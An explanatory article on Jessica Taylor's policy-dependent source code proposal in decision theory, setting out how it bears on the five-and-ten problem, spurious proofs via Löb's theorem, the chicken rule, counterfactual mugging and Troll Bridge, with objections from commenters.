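# Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code and its answers to the five-and-ten and Troll Bridge problems

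## Asking what a known program would have done otherwise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, and most versions have the agent compare what would happen under each available action. This comparison is hard to make sense of when the agent is a deterministic computer program and knows that it is. Such a program will return one particular action, and returning any other is logically impossible. To get around this, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in April 2020 that an agent asking "what if I had acted otherwise?" should suppose that it would have been running a different program. Taylor called the idea policy-dependent source code and argued for it with a story about a robot.

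The robot studies physics, works out that it is a machine, and reads its own source code, A. It also believes it has free will, meaning only that it can take either action X or action Y. It takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations it had when it chose, and A necessarily returns X. But the robot remembers having had a choice and wants to stay consistent with its past self, so it still believes it could have taken Y. If it could have, there should be a possible world with the same physics and the same program in which it takes Y.

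The imagined world, in which A returns Y, contains a contradiction. A is a fixed computation, like 7 × 8, so anyone who works through it line by line on the robot's observations will get X, even in that world. A therefore returns both X and Y there, although X is not Y. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we can prove both that taking Y makes the robot rich and that taking Y destroys it. This is true even though the robot learned A's output only afterwards, because logic had already fixed that output.

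A policy is a function from everything an agent has observed so far to an action. Source code is the program that implements a policy. Many programs can implement the same policy, but each deterministic program implements exactly one, which is the source of the robot's problem. Supposing that A returns Y, when A provably returns X, is a logical counterfactual. It contradicts logic, whereas an ordinary counterfactual ("if I had struck the match") contradicts only the facts.

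Philosophers also call these suppositions counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that they knew of no formal method for evaluating them that would serve decision theory. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. People can imagine how internet cryptography would collapse if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and they could presumably still imagine it after someone proved that P does not equal NP. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that, in a purely formal sense, no consequence of a falsehood is more valid than any other.

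### The five-and-ten problem

The robot asks its question after it has acted, when little depends on the answer, but an agent that has yet to act needs the answer before it can act. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) aims to show how an agent that reasons about itself can fail to do so.

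If the agent reasons with probabilities and is certain that it will not take the $10, its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero. The outcome is worse if the agent reasons with logical proofs, because it then gets a bad answer instead of no answer.

Demski and Garrabrant use a proof-based agent, which chooses an action by searching for proofs about what its actions lead to. It has its own source code and that of its "universe", a tiny program that pays 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of one where x is larger than y, and the $10 if the search runs out. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, where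 "if P then Q" is a material conditional, meaning "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false.

Take the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", and call it S. It looks plainly wrong. But consider what happens if it has a proof:

1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. Having taken the $5, it gets 5. The first half of S is true.
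3. It has not taken the $10. The second half of S is a conditional whose "if" part is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. Nothing in this reasoning went beyond the two programs, and PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Up to step 4, the argument is circular because it establishes only that the statement would be true if the agent proved it. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, completes the proof. By this theorem, whenever a system such as PA proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S.

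The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". (Logicians have standard ways of constructing such sentences.) Suppose L has a proof. PA can verify proofs, so it also proves that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable. The starting assumption was that if S is provable, then S. Together, these two statements imply "if L is provable, then S", which is L. This reasoning is a proof of L, so L is provable and S follows.

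The statement PA proves, "if I take the $10 I get 0", is true as a material conditional because the agent does not take the $10, but it is useless as advice. A statement that gives an action a bad result and is true only because the agent does not take that action is a spurious counterfactual. Thinking for longer does not help the agent, and neither does experience, since it never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

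This comes partly from the way the example is set up. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the action that a proof triggers. An agent that treats the two actions alike and looks at short proofs first will take the $10, because the genuine proofs about such a simple universe are very short. But if the universe is replaced with one that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do.

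*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies when the derivation works. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy as if before its observations came in.) The paper's agent searches, action by action, for a proof of what the action yields, and then takes the action with the best result. Suppose it is provable that this agent takes the $5. Then it is provable that it does not take the $10, and hence that "if I take the $10 I get 0". If the agent finds that spurious proof before a proof of the $10's real payoff, it does take the $5, and Löb's theorem completes the argument as before. The argument cannot hold in general, because a mirror-image argument would then show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. It works only when the agent knows enough about its own search order to be sure that the spurious proof would come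 first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) gives an agent that meets this condition and fails because a malicious proof searcher supplies it with a spurious but valid proof.

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013) attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent that needs only a proof that its chosen action reaches some fixed goal avoids it, because the "if" part of the one conditional it relies on is true. The problem returns if the agent has a fallback action that it abandons only on proof that something else is better, because it then has to evaluate an action it may not take.

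Demski and Garrabrant do not think it helps an agent much that real machines are never quite certain what they will do. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when reasoning about that 95% case. Uncertainty can also let an agent consider the other action while leaving it with unreasonable expectations about what would follow. Their example is an agent that always goes left, knows that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could send it right, and expects that an agent with damaged circuits would suffer other harm. If it always goes left because of that expectation, its reasoning is faulty.

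### The chicken rule

The standard repair for proof-based agents is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov arrived at the rule in 2011 and phrased it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is the first step of the agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). That agent then finds a proof of what each action yields and takes the action with the best result.

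The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. From the universe's code alone, PA proves "if I take the $10 I get 10". If it also proved the spurious "if I take the $10 I get 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, since both statements can be true only in that case. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, then, it has no such spurious proof, so the agent finds the correct ones and takes the $10. The rule is never triggered, but it prevents the spurious proof because the agent would follow it if that proof existed.

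To play chicken, the agent has to know whether a proof exists anywhere among infinitely many candidates. No ordinary program can determine this in general, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers such questions. The result is more a definition of good choice than a program anyone could run. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, that an agent able to rewrite itself might delete the rule, and that the rule works badly when proofs are replaced by probabilities. But Benson-Tilsen also proves that, within the paper's class of simple agents, an agent can be sure of the best outcome only if it plays chicken or does something that amounts to it, such as starting each search from the highest conceivable payoff. Agents that play chicken still fail on another problem, Troll Bridge.

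### Counterfactual nonrealism

Until shortly before April 2020, Taylor held a view called counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. There are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. The agent can still choose because it does not know, before acting, which action it will take. Several actions are possible as far as it knows, and it can ask what follows if it takes each one. These "ifs" are material conditionals. The agent picks the action with the best guaranteed result, and never needs a world in which the program A returns something A does not return.

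Taylor had developed this view as subjective implication decision theory in March 2020. The theory starts from what an agent can observe and do, and treats a belief about the world as meaningful when some course of action could show it to be false. Such an agent can hold "I run on computer C" as a law, but not "I will take action X", which it can refute by taking Y. To refute the claim about C, the agent would have to act differently from C at the same moment. It cannot learn C's action in advance by simulating C, because the moment will have passed by the time the simulation catches up. So the agent can accept that it runs on a deterministic machine and still regard its next action as open.

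On five-and-ten, the agent reasons that if it picks up the $10 bill, then C picks it up, so the bill ends up in C's hand and the agent gets 10. The same reasoning gives 5 for the other bill, so the agent takes the $10. The theory also handles a problem in which C and an identical second computer each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The agent gets 10 if the other computer cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. Since identical machines with identical observations do the same thing, the agent infers that if it defects, the other computer defects. It therefore expects 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates. Taylor noticed after writing up the theory that it doesn't rule out spurious counterfactuals. It is closely related to proof-based UDT and also needs the chicken rule.

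By April, Taylor had come to see two faults in nonrealism, neither of which the chicken rule fixes. One concerns judging an action from outside. The conditionals that guide a choice are informative only while the agent doesn't know the outcome. Suppose a robot takes the $5, and an observer with a faster computer has already run its code. For the observer, both "if the robot takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the robot takes the $10, it gets a million" are true, and neither bears on whether the robot made a mistake. Agents with different knowledge therefore have no shared basis for calling an action good or bad. One commenter replied to Taylor that the agent who knows more is simply more right, but knowing more doesn't help here, because it makes the observer's conditionals about the $10 vacuous. Soares and Fallenstein give an example. They take a decision procedure that does well when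 it reasons about itself, and use it to find the best action for a different program, one that always picks "low" from among low, medium and high. Because that program provably never picks medium, the procedure can prove that medium would bring the top payoff, and if it considers medium before high, it recommends medium.

More recently, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) embrace this restriction in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They require a model of an agent to leave out whatever the agent is certain will not happen. In its strong form, this requirement rules out counterfactuals about actions the agent is sure it will not take. They interpret "I should have gone into room B" as a lesson for the next pair of rooms, but grant that not every use of counterfactuals can be reinterpreted this way.

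The other fault is that a nonrealist agent can disagree with its earlier self, as in counterfactual mugging, a problem Demski and Garrabrant trace to Nesov in 2009. In Taylor's version, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent would hand over $10 if asked, and then flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $10. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, the agent knows that paying means losing $10 and refusing means losing nothing, so it refuses. Had it chosen before the flip, it would have resolved to pay, because paying gains $499,995 on average and refusing gains nothing.

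Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent but more ordinary game with cards. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws low, showing the card costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob to state p = 1/2 and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws high. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average and never showing costs 25, so before drawing she would want to commit to never showing her card.

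In March, Taylor had suspected that the solution lay in the theory of personal identity, and that problems like counterfactual mugging did not fit the view of an agent as one continuous individual who observes and acts step by step. The April proposal keeps the agent but varies its whole policy, rather than a single action considered after the coin has landed. The policy includes what the agent would do if the coin had landed the other way.

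## How policy-dependent source code works, and what it does to five-and-ten

In Taylor's analysis, the robot that read its source code, took X and then wondered about Y set up its question wrongly. It changed the action in its imagination but kept the memory of having read A. Taylor argues that the memory has to change too:

1. A deterministic program, provided it halts, implements exactly one policy.
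2. The robot's actual policy gives X when the robot reads that its code is A. A policy that gives Y at that point is a different policy, even if the two agree everywhere else.
3. A robot with this other policy must therefore run a different program. Call it B.
4. A robot that runs B and reads its own code sees B, so it never sees A.

The imagined world now contains no contradiction, because A still returns X there, as it does everywhere, but the robot is not running A. One commenter pointed out that step 4 assumes the robot reads its code correctly, and that if its action depends on the reading, someone could have a reason to tamper with what it sees.

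A robot that would take Y on seeing A never sees A, so what it does depends on its policy for seeing B. The argument therefore has the odd consequence that "I would take Y on seeing A" can be true of a robot that takes X.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had raised a similar idea in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory. In that theory, an agent considers a logical counterfactual, asking what would happen if the theory itself, understood as a mathematical function, recommended something else. Schwarz asked why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other action. This is an ordinary supposition because such agents are possible.

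Schwarz also objected that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood has beliefs that break the laws of probability, because it remains certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that arithmetic rules out. Taylor's proposal avoids this because the agent instead supposes that it runs a different program. But Schwarz also worried about what a decision procedure would have answered in all other problems if it had answered one differently, and that worry applies to Taylor's proposal too.

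### Observations that depend on later choices

The proposal conflicts with an assumption that Taylor calls linear interactive causality, which says that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions. A standard model of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a hidden state and each action can affect only later states. Suppose the robot reads its code at noon and acts at one o'clock. In the standard model, changing the action doesn't change the noon reading, which is how A got into the robot's imagined world. In Taylor's proposal, the noon reading depends on the robot's whole policy, including what it would do at one o'clock and what it would do after readings it never gets.

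The robot's program is in place before noon and determines both what the robot reads and what it does, so a different action at one o'clock implies a different program at noon, without any signal traveling back in time. But the analysis does get harder, because the agent can no longer hold the past fixed while it considers its next move. Taylor regards this as the proposal's main problem and suggests looking for simpler classes of environment in which linear interactive causality is a safe assumption. Taylor adds that it is never a safe assumption when an agent is learning its own source code.

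The agent also has to be updateless about its observations. If it first becomes certain that it runs A and then supposes that it acts differently, it must again imagine A returning something A does not return. So it compares whole policies as if it had not yet read its code, and what it would read depends on the policy. Such an agent also pays in counterfactual mugging.

Taylor presents the proposal as a way to interpret UDT for an agent that lives in a deterministic world and can study its physics. In Taylor's view, UDT makes sense when a problem already separates the agent from the environment and specifies the consequences of each policy. The difficulty about free will and determinism arises when the agent is part of the world it studies.

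In the comments, Abram Demski asked Taylor whether the agent was supposed to be updateless about logic as well as observations. An agent that set aside everything it had proved would have no good reason to trust its beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour, because working that out takes reasoning and a good initial guess is not enough. Taylor replied that the agent should learn from logic and be updateless only about observations. It keeps the proof that A returns X and sets aside only the observation that it runs A.

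Demski both liked and hated this answer. It treats uncertainty about logic in a radically different way from uncertainty about the world, which still felt wrong to Demski. But nobody had found a way to treat the two alike, except by having the agent update on everything.

### Five-and-ten with two programs

Taylor's original proposal does not discuss five-and-ten, and this example is not Taylor's. Suppose the agent reads its source code before choosing a bill, and the code could be either of two programs. Whatever it reads, program A takes the $5 and program B takes the $10. A policy specifies which bill to take for each of the two possible readings, so there are four policies.

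| Policy | Program that implements it | What the agent reads | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 on seeing A, $5 on seeing B | A | "A" | 5 |
| $10 on seeing A, $10 on seeing B | B | "B" | 10 |
| $10 on seeing A, $5 on seeing B | neither | ? | ? |
| $5 on seeing A, $10 on seeing B | neither | ? | ? |

The policies "always $5" and "always $10" each come with a program, a reading and a payoff that are consistent with one another, so the agent can compare the two payoffs and prefer $10.

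The policy "$10 on seeing A, $5 on seeing B" is harder. Neither A nor B implements it, because A takes the $5 on reading "A" and B takes the $10 on reading "B". It needs a third program, C, but an agent that runs C reads "C", and the policy doesn't specify an action for that reading. If C takes the $5 on reading anything other than "A", the agent gets $5, even though it would have taken the $10 on seeing A.

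Adding C to the list also creates new policies. With three programs to read, there are eight possible policies, but the three programs implement only three of them. With n programs there are 2ⁿ policies, which is always more than n. Even the complete list of programs that always halt leaves some policies out. No program on that list implements the policy "do the opposite of what the program I am reading does when it reads itself", because when such a program read itself, it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

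So whoever sets up the problem has to choose a family of programs and compare only the policies those programs implement. The agent loses nothing by ignoring a policy that no program implements, since no machine could follow it, but it may miss a better policy that only programs outside the family implement.

A machine that runs A still takes the $5, whatever decision theory recommends. But an observer who has already run A can now say something informative about the $10. If the policy had been "always $10", the machine would have run B and got 10, so "always $5" was the worse policy. Under counterfactual nonrealism, the same observer's conditionals about the $10 are all vacuously true.

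### Why the spurious proof loses its force

Demski expected that an agent which learns from proofs would still face spurious ones, such as a proof of "if I take the $10 I get 0", and need something like the chicken rule. Taylor replied that a spurious proof needs a proof of "I will take this action", which relies on a proof of what a particular program returns. An agent that accepts policy-dependent source code believes that if it acted differently, it would be running a different program.

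In the two-program example, the reply works like this:

1. PA proves "A takes the $5". This is a fact about a computation, and it holds whichever policy the agent supposes.
2. To get from there to "I take the $5", the agent needs the further premise "I run A".
3. When the agent evaluates the policy "always $10", it supposes that it runs B, so the premise is false in the case it is considering.
4. The agent therefore cannot conclude, in that case, that it leaves the $10 behind. B takes the $10 and the universe pays 10, so "if I take the $10 I get 0" is false there.

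PA still proves "if A takes the $10, the payoff is 0", because A does not take the $10. But this conditional doesn't affect the agent's choice, since A takes the $5 in every case the agent compares.

The derivation by Löb's theorem also fails, because it needs an agent that takes the $5 when it finds a proof of the spurious sentence S. An agent that ranks policies by what their programs would earn does not do this, so PA cannot prove the premise "if S is provable, then S" this way.

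Taylor concluded that the chicken rule is unnecessary. Taylor's agent can evaluate the alternatives even when it has a proof of what it will do, so it also does not need the halting oracle that goes with the rule.

However, the argument relies on the step from "always $10" to "I run B and get 10", which comes from the agent's world model, not from logic. Taylor suggests that this model could map each policy to a probability distribution over the observations to expect. Such a model already contains the answers to questions about other policies. Physics and other theories constrain the model but don't fully determine it.

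In the example, the table serves as the world model. If it had paired "always $10" with a world in which the $10 bill is a worthless forgery, the agent would have taken the $5, and no contradiction would have alerted it to the mistake. Demski had also asked about exploration, in which an agent sometimes tries actions that look bad to find out what they yield. Taylor answered that this concerns whether the world model is good, and that learning a good one is a problem for every approach.

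That is true, but it limits what the reply achieves on five-and-ten. The agent with the chicken rule can prove from the universe's code that the $10 is worth 10. Taylor's agent can consider taking the $10 without contradiction, but whether it values the $10 correctly depends on a model that Taylor had not specified.

### Which program to suppose

One commenter objected that many programs take the $10 and nothing determines which of them the agent should imagine as B. B might be a copy of A with one line changed, or a program that compares the two bills and picks the larger. The commenter argued that if no particular B is the right one, the question of what would have happened has no definite answer. Taylor made the proposal partly to give observers a shared basis for judging whether the robot chose well, but they would then still lack one.

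Taylor conceded that the alternative program is underdetermined. Taylor said that this does not matter in most decision problems and that one can assume a family of programs in some others, but that theoretical problems remain. The commenter had also suggested that the proposal would suit someone who denies that there are facts about logical counterfactuals but accepts them about some other counterfactuals. Taylor confirmed that this was the motivation.

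In five-and-ten, the choice of B does not matter because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes. Every program that takes the $10 gets 10, so two observers who imagine different programs will still agree that the robot should have taken it. They may disagree if the payoff also depends on how the program reaches its decision. Running the robot's code for longer would not settle that disagreement, because they already agree about what the robot did and disagree only about which program to compare it with.

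#### The smallest edit

In a reply reproduced in *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Darmani suggested a simple rule for picking the program. The agent should suppose that it runs A', a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Darmani based the rule on twin networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to answer counterfactual questions.

Suppose that it rains with a probability of 50%, that a sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and that either one makes the grass wet. We see that the sprinkler is on and ask whether the grass would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off. We make two copies of the model that share the same weather. In the first copy, the sprinkler is on, so it is not raining. In the second, we replace the rule for the sprinkler with "off" and keep the dry weather. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass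 is dry. The sprinkler can be off in dry weather in this copy without contradiction because we removed the rule that would have turned it on.

For the robot, one copy of the world contains A and the other contains A', and the two share everything that does not depend on the program. Darmani pointed to work with colleagues on programming languages that can carry out such edits. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents one called Omega, which can answer questions such as how likely it is that a drug that failed at one dose would have worked at twice that dose. Taylor replied that A' is a specific version of policy-dependent source code that changes the program as little as possible, and that the basic idea seemed sound.

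To get the $10, the exception for "in this situation" has to cover the choice between these two bills whatever the robot has read about itself. Suppose A' differs from A only in taking the $10 on reading "A". A robot that runs A' will read "A'", so it will behave just like A and take the $5. This is the same problem as with program C.

Another commenter, comparing methods for counterfactuals in general, observed that Pearl's approach avoids contradictory facts but requires deciding which facts to edit. There are often many possible edits, and they can lead to different probabilities. The commenter was happy to treat this as design freedom, which is reasonable for someone building a machine but less satisfactory for Taylor, who wanted there to be a fact about what would have happened. Preferring the smallest edit settles the choice only if there is some reason to think it is the right one,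 and Taylor suspected that special cases inserted into a program could do badly on Troll Bridge.

#### Source code as a prediction

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, compared the robot's source code to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. An agent that compares policies imagines a different forecast for each one. Taylor agreed that learning "my source code is A" is much like learning "the predictor expects me to do whatever A does". Imagining another program then corresponds to imagining another forecast.

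Kosoy thought that her own theory, which she then called quasi-Bayesianism and later infra-Bayesianism, had essentially solved the problem of counterfactuals. In this theory, an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that the agent chooses the policy with the highest minimum expected value over the set, as if an adversary were picking the distribution. Different policies can have different worst cases, and in this respect Kosoy accepted the analogy with source code that varies with the policy. The agent's beliefs include counterfactuals from the start, much as Taylor's world model does.

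The comparison makes it easier to accept that an observation could depend on a policy, since a predictor could have made a different forecast for a different policy without contradiction. But a forecast of an agent's behavior contains only actions, so the policy determines what an accurate forecast would be. A program also has a way of arriving at its actions, which the policy does not determine. That method affects the payoff in Troll Bridge but not in five-and-ten.

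## Troll Bridge and the choice of substitute program

In Troll Bridge, an agent can cross a river by a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth +10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and crossing when the troll blows up the bridge is worth -10. The troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version of the problem, a crossing counts as dumb exactly when PA, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent. The agent knows the troll's rule.

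The result comes from the researcher Sam Eisenstat, whose *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* does not include a troll. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if PA proves "if P, then Q" and has no proof of "if P, then not Q", or only a much longer one, then Q would happen if P were true. Eisenstat's agent can take a safe action that yields 5 or a risky one that yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. It takes the risky action only if it finds a proof that this would yield 10. PA proves "if the agent takes the risky action, it gets 0" and does not prove the opposite, so by Garrabrant's conjecture the risky action would have yielded 0. But hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, and if it is, the action would have yielded 10.

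### A proof that the bridge will explode

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is the standard account and includes the story of the troll. Its proof-based agent looks first for a proof that crossing yields +10, then for a proof that staying yields +10, and then for proofs that either action yields 0. It acts on the first proof it finds and stays off the bridge if it finds none. Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

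1. Suppose PA proves T.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays +10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. One crossing cannot have two different payoffs, so either proof, combined with T, gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if I cross, I get +10", because the "if" part is false. The agent crosses whenever that sentence has a proof, and PA can check that it has one. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
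5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves T, then T is true. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if T is provable, then T".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

The agent finds this proof, finds another that staying pays 0, and stays. (Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this is not valid in general, but the order above avoids the problem.)

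One commenter put the argument more simply. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its logic is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. So if the agent crosses, its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will explode.

Demski does not blame this agent for staying, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode looks wrong, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat traces the fault to the inference in step 2, which goes backward from the action to the proof search that caused it. That inference is logically valid, and Eisenstat knew of no good way to block it in logic as we do in the sprinkler example, where we cut the link between the sprinkler and the weather.

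### An agent that should weigh the odds

A second version replaces proofs with probabilities. The agent assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes. Its chicken rule is now to cross if it is certain that it will not cross, and to stay if it is certain that it will. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross.

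Suppose again that T is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of what it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing. Only the chicken rule could then have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and T is true. Since T is true if it is provable, Löb's theorem gives a proof of T, and the agent stays.

This agent's refusal to cross is unjustified, because it could have weighed the risk of an explosion. Suppose the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001 instead of 10. Crossing is then the better choice unless the agent thinks an explosion is more than 99.99999% likely. The agent still refuses, because the proof makes it certain that the bridge would explode, even if it would otherwise have thought a flaw in its logic very unlikely.

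Experience does not protect the agent either. Demski considers agents that use logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences through a simulated market in which traders bet on them. Such an agent also occasionally acts at random, and the troll punishes it for crossing at random. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

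The chicken rule works in five-and-ten because the $10 bill is worth 10 whatever the agent's reason for taking it, so a proof that taking it pays nothing would not make that conclusion true. In Troll Bridge, once the agent proves that crossing is bad, it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason. The proof therefore makes its own conclusion true, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires. The proof-based agent has no explicit chicken rule, but it starts its search from the highest payoff, which has the same effect in step 4. Demski calls the chicken rule's failure here a catch-22, because dropping the rule would bring back the far more common spurious proofs of five-and-ten.

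### The smoking lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion problem, a well-known objection to evidential decision theory. Under that theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the action. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though refusing does not remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the flaw in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion. The flaw would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, so the agent treats crossing as a sign of the flaw. Demski considers Troll Bridge the better example of the two.

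Some readers thought the agent was reasoning sensibly. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player believes that only poor players give up their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and so concludes that the sacrifice would fail. Demski conceded that a player who has independent reasons to think a move is bad can reasonably expect to play worse after making it. The mistake is to call a move bad only because making it would show that the player is bad. Demski was sure that the probabilistic agent makes this mistake but less sure about the proof-based one.

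### Taylor's answer

In the April 2020 comments, Demski listed Troll Bridge among the problems that an agent with policy-dependent source code would still face. Taylor replied that whether it is a problem "depends on how the source code counterfactual is evaluated". Taylor called many ways of choosing the substitute program "stupid", such as inserting special cases into the code, and said a troll could punish them.

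Taylor did not claim to have solved Troll Bridge and said the proposal was by no means well worked out. Taylor saw an advantage in having no known obstacle to working it out, whereas a theory of logical counterfactuals has to deal with contradictions from the start.

Taylor did not work through Troll Bridge, so the analysis in the rest of this section is not Taylor's. The first version is fairly easy for an agent that follows the proposal and weighs probabilities. The payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, and PA's consistency does not depend on the agent's program. So every program that crosses gets the same payoff, and an agent that is almost sure PA is consistent expects almost +10 from crossing.

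Step 2 of the proof that the bridge will explode assumes that the agent's code is fixed and uses that code to infer why the agent crossed. Taylor's agent supposes that if it crossed, it would be running a different program. That program may cross for another reason, so the agent cannot infer from crossing that PA is inconsistent.

But we can change the troll's rule to suit the agent. Armstrong had objected that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proofs. Demski answered by having the troll blow up the bridge in that case too. For Taylor's agent, we can have the troll read the program and blow up the bridge unless the program crosses because it expects to gain. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar troll, which blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has positive expected value.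 With this kind of troll, it matters which program the agent supposes it would be running.

#### A program with "cross here" inserted

Suppose the agent runs a program A that stays off the bridge. To evaluate crossing, it imagines A with one line added, "cross here", which is the kind of minimal edit Darmani suggested. The edited program crosses even though it still calculates that staying is better, so the troll blows up the bridge. The agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, and stays.

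The result is circular, even though it involves no contradiction or spurious proof. A stays because the imagined program with the extra line does badly, but that program needs the extra line only because A stays. If A crossed because it expected to gain, making it cross would require no edit, and crossing would be worth +10. The minimal-edit rule therefore supports whichever choice the agent already makes.

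#### A program that crosses because it expects to gain

Now suppose the agent imagines a program B that compares the two actions, finds crossing better and crosses. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and B gets +10. The agent compares +10 with 0 and crosses.

However, B has to be a program that actually reaches this conclusion. The probabilistic agent with the chicken rule also crosses whenever it expects to gain, but it never expects to, because it trusts the proof of T. So B needs a way to avoid that proof, and the proposal does not include one. The agent also needs a reason to imagine B instead of A with a line added.

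#### A mixture of programs

If the agent doesn't know which program it would be running, it can give each kind a probability. Let p be the probability that the program is one the troll punishes. Crossing is then worth

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p,

so the agent should cross if p is below one half. It expects 8 from crossing if p is 0.1 and −2 if p is 0.6. If the explosion costs only 0.000001, it crosses unless p is above 99.99999%. Here the agent does weigh the odds, as Demski wanted. But p comes from the agent's world model, and two agents with different values of p can disagree about whether to cross without either of them having made a mistake in logic.

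If the agent does cross, its own program implements the policy "cross", so proofs about that program matter again. If a proof of T would make the agent lower the value it puts on crossing, the agent would stay, and T would be true because the agent does not cross. Löb's theorem would then apply again. To be safe, the agent needs a world model whose value for crossing does not simply follow from such proofs. Demski's own solutions to Troll Bridge have the same requirement.

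### Expectations that do not follow from proofs

In the exchange with Taylor, Demski suggested two ways to escape Troll Bridge. One is to treat counterfactuals as basic beliefs. These are subject to little more than the rule that if the agent crosses, whatever it believed would happen must happen. The agent can then accept a proof of T and still believe that crossing would go well. This means giving up the counterfactual nonrealism that Taylor had defended.

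The other way is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. By the usual definition, the probability of an explosion given crossing is the probability of both divided by the probability of crossing. If T is proved, crossing safely has zero probability, so the ratio makes an explosion certain if the agent crosses. An agent that doesn't use this definition could avoid that conclusion, and Demski claimed that it could handle both five-and-ten and Troll Bridge.

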